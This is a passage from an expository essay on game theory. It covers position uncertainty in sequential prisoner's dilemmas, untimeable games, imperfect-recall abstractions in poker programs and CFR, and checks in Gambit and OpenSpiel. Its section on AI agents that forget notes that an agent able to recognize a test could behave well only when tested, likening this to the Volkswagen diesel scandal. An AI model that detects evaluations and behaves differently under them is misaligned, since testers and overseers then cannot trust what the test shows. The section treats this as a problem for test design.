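Gallice and Monzón extend the argument to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player meets all the others. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and defecting against a cooperator pays 1 + g. If players see at least two predecessors, everyone cooperates in an equilibrium whenever

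g ≤ 1 − 2m/(n + m − 1).

For five players who see two predecessors, g can be at most 1/3. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested this prediction with groups of five. They classified about 30% of participants as behaving as the theory predicts and most as free riders. In an earlier public-goods experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, about 25% fit the theory, most of the rest were willing to cooperate if others did, and few were free riders. The theory thus seems to describe a minority of similar size in both experiments, and how the rest behave seems to depend on the game.

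Anwar and colleagues collected some of the choices by asking participants in advance what they would do in every situation they might face. A computer can then apply these answers in any order, so participants learn nothing from the timing. But Jakobsen and colleagues don't count submitting a plan as playing the game tree. Anwar and colleagues also had participants make choices during play and found no significant difference in cooperation between the two methods.

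### Are games without a timing real?

Jakobsen and colleagues claim that untimeable games can't model any real situation, because nobody can keep the players from learning what they are not supposed to know. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as the view that such games are merely an artefact of the formalism, and they call games with cyclic timing "truly obscure".

Economists nevertheless use hidden orders to model ordinary situations. A donor may know that some people gave before her without knowing how many. Doval and Ely (2020), in *Sequential Information Design*, consider an analyst who knows the payoffs but not the extensive form, and ask which outcomes are possible in an equilibrium of some extensive form.

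The main disagreement is over what players know about time. The donor has a watch and a calendar, but she can't use them to work out her place in the order unless she also knows something about when the fundraiser started. Jakobsen and colleagues' own model of unreliable clocks allows players not to know when the game began. In that model, an organizer can run any game exactly as drawn if each player moves only once, as in the games of Nishihara and of Gallice and Monzón.

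A computer that answers a single request may be in the same position if it can't observe earlier activity on the network. Kovařík and colleagues use a framework that gives all players a common clock, but even they concede in a footnote that letting players miss some steps would arguably be more natural.

If players do share a clock, even a little information about the order of play can destroy cooperation. Suppose the organizer of the two-player dilemma with a temptation of 8 chooses a random starting time from 1 to 10. The first player moves at that time, and the second player moves one unit later. A player who moves at time 11 knows that she is second, so she defects. A player who moves at time 10 and has heard of no defection knows that, if she is first, the other player will defect at time 11 anyway, so she defects too. The same reasoning applies at time 9, and so on down to time 1. Mutual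 defection is the only equilibrium, even with a thousand starting times instead of ten.

The original plan is still an approximate equilibrium, though. If both players intend to cooperate, the only profitable deviation is to defect at time 11. Defecting then raises a player's payoff by 3, but she can do it in only one game out of 20, so her average gain is 0.15. People who ignore such small gains could still cooperate.

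A schedule with no last moment avoids the unraveling. Suppose the organizer starts the game with probability 1/10 in each minute until it begins. A player who moves in the first minute knows that she is first and cooperates, because defecting would leave her with 0. A player who moves later and has heard of no defection is second with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Defecting is then worth 8 · 0.53 ≈ 4.2, less than the 5 from cooperating, so cooperation is an exact equilibrium. Both schedules leak the same amount of information by the measure of Jakobsen and colleagues, since the distributions of the first and second player's times are 0.1 apart, but a player can learn that nobody moves after her only under the schedule with a last moment.

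Gallice and Monzón find similar robustness when players receive a noisy signal about their place in the line. Even a player whose signal suggests that she is last must be willing to contribute. With ten players who see two predecessors, the required r rises as the signal improves:

| Probability that the signal is correct | Required r |
|---|---|
| 10% (no information) | 2.22 |
| 20% | 2.48 |
| 50% | 3.64 |
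| 90% | 7.59 |

As long as the signal is never certain, some r below n is enough.

The claim that untimeable games model nothing real is therefore too strong when players move once and don't know when the game started or will end. It is more convincing when players share a clock and a deadline, or when they move several times and can measure the time between their turns. A modeller who draws a cyclic tree should state what the players know about time, because the tree doesn't show it.

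### Forgetting on purpose

Designers of poker programs often give up perfect recall to save memory. They group similar hands and solve a smaller game in which the program distinguishes hands only by group. If a program uses ten groups in each of hold'em's four betting rounds, perfect recall requires it to remember its group from every round, which gives 10⁴ = 10,000 cases in the last round for each way the betting can go. A program that forgets the earlier groups can use the same memory to sort its final hands into 10,000 groups. It loses information about how the hand developed, which often matters little by then, but it can distinguish its current hands much more finely.

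Jakobsen and colleagues point out that a program playing such a strategy still has perfect recall in the actual game. Only the simplified game it used to compute the strategy has imperfect recall.

The usual guarantee for CFR doesn't cover these simplified games. In their 2012 paper on CFR with imperfect recall, Lanctot and colleagues identified a class of games in which a guarantee still holds. To test whether a game belongs to this class, split each information set into parts so that the player would have perfect recall. The game is *well-formed* if, for any two parts of the same information set, one can pair their leaves so that

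- the player passes through the same later information sets and takes the same actions on the way to both leaves,
- the other players have the same sequences at both leaves,
- her payoffs at the two leaves differ by a factor that is the same for all pairs,
- the chance probabilities of the two leaves also differ by a factor that is the same for all pairs.

In die-roll poker, for example, which is one of the test games, each player privately rolls a die and bets, then privately rolls a second die and bets again, and the higher sum wins. After the second roll, a player who rolled 1 and then 5 is in the same position as one who rolled 5 and then 1, if the betting was the same. She can therefore forget the separate rolls and remember only the sum, which reduces 36 cases to 11. The resulting game lacks perfect recall but is well-formed, because we can pair leaves that have the same opposing rolls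 and the same bets, and both factors are 1.

CFR works here because actions rank the same way in every part of an information set. Counterfactual values depend only on payoffs, chance, the other players' actions and the player's own later actions. If these are the same in each part up to constant factors, the regrets in one part are a fixed multiple of those in another, so keeping regret low in the merged set keeps it low in every part. The resulting bound applies to both the simplified game and the full game with perfect recall.

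Kuhn poker with a forgotten card isn't well-formed. When player 1 calls a bet, she always loses with the jack and always wins with the king, and multiplying a loss by a positive factor can't make it a win. The penalty kick game fails for a similar reason, because choosing left the second time can score after an earlier left but never after an earlier right.

Lanctot and colleagues also allow payoffs that match only approximately. The bound then has an extra term that depends on the size of the mismatch and doesn't shrink with more rounds. In die-roll poker, phantom tic-tac-toe and the dice game Bluff, they found that forgetting saved a significant amount of memory with a small increase in regret.

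Groups of real poker hands rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, because similar hands don't win equally often and a player's opponent can't hold the same cards she does. The evidence that forgetting helps in poker therefore comes mostly from matches. Kevin Waugh and colleagues reported in 2009 that their programs with imperfect recall were stronger than comparable programs with perfect recall, and that one had won two events at the 2008 computer poker competition. According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, imperfect-recall abstractions have been a crucial part of leading poker solvers.

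These successes don't carry over to every game in which players forget. Tewolde and colleagues note that simplified poker games are highly structured because their designers want them to resemble a game with perfect recall. A program that discards unimportant details has an easier problem than a player who has forgotten something she needs.

### AI agents that forget

Organizers also make the same programs forget between matches, wiping their memories and replaying the hands with the seats swapped. Jakobsen and colleagues explain that people can't forget on command, so matches against humans usually involve two human players in separate rooms. Each plays a copy of the program, and one gets the cards that the program holds in the other room. In the simulation problems of Tewolde and colleagues, the agent must not be able to recognize a test, because it could then behave well only when tested.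 They compare this to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests. An agent that passes a test and is then deployed is absentminded, so the game has no exact timing. The tester therefore has to keep the agent from remembering earlier tests and from using a clock or a date to work out whether it has been deployed.

### What the software checks

Gambit, a free software library for analyzing finite games, can check whether a game tree has perfect recall, which its sequence-form solvers require. This check covers only memory, so the coin game and the two-player dilemma pass it. To test whether a tree has an exact timing, a user can build the merged graph and run the cycle test on it.

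OpenSpiel, a collection of games and algorithms from DeepMind, represents games as programs instead of stored trees. Whoever writes a game has to supply an information state for each player, which the documentation says should have perfect recall. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the information state can be the list of moves but not the current board, because different orders of play can lead to the same board. OpenSpiel's phantom tic-tac-toe has a setting for whether players learn how many moves have taken place, including failed attempts. If they do, all nodes in an information set lie at the same depth. By default they don't, so the depths can differ, and pauses must be added before using an algorithm that assumes equal depths.
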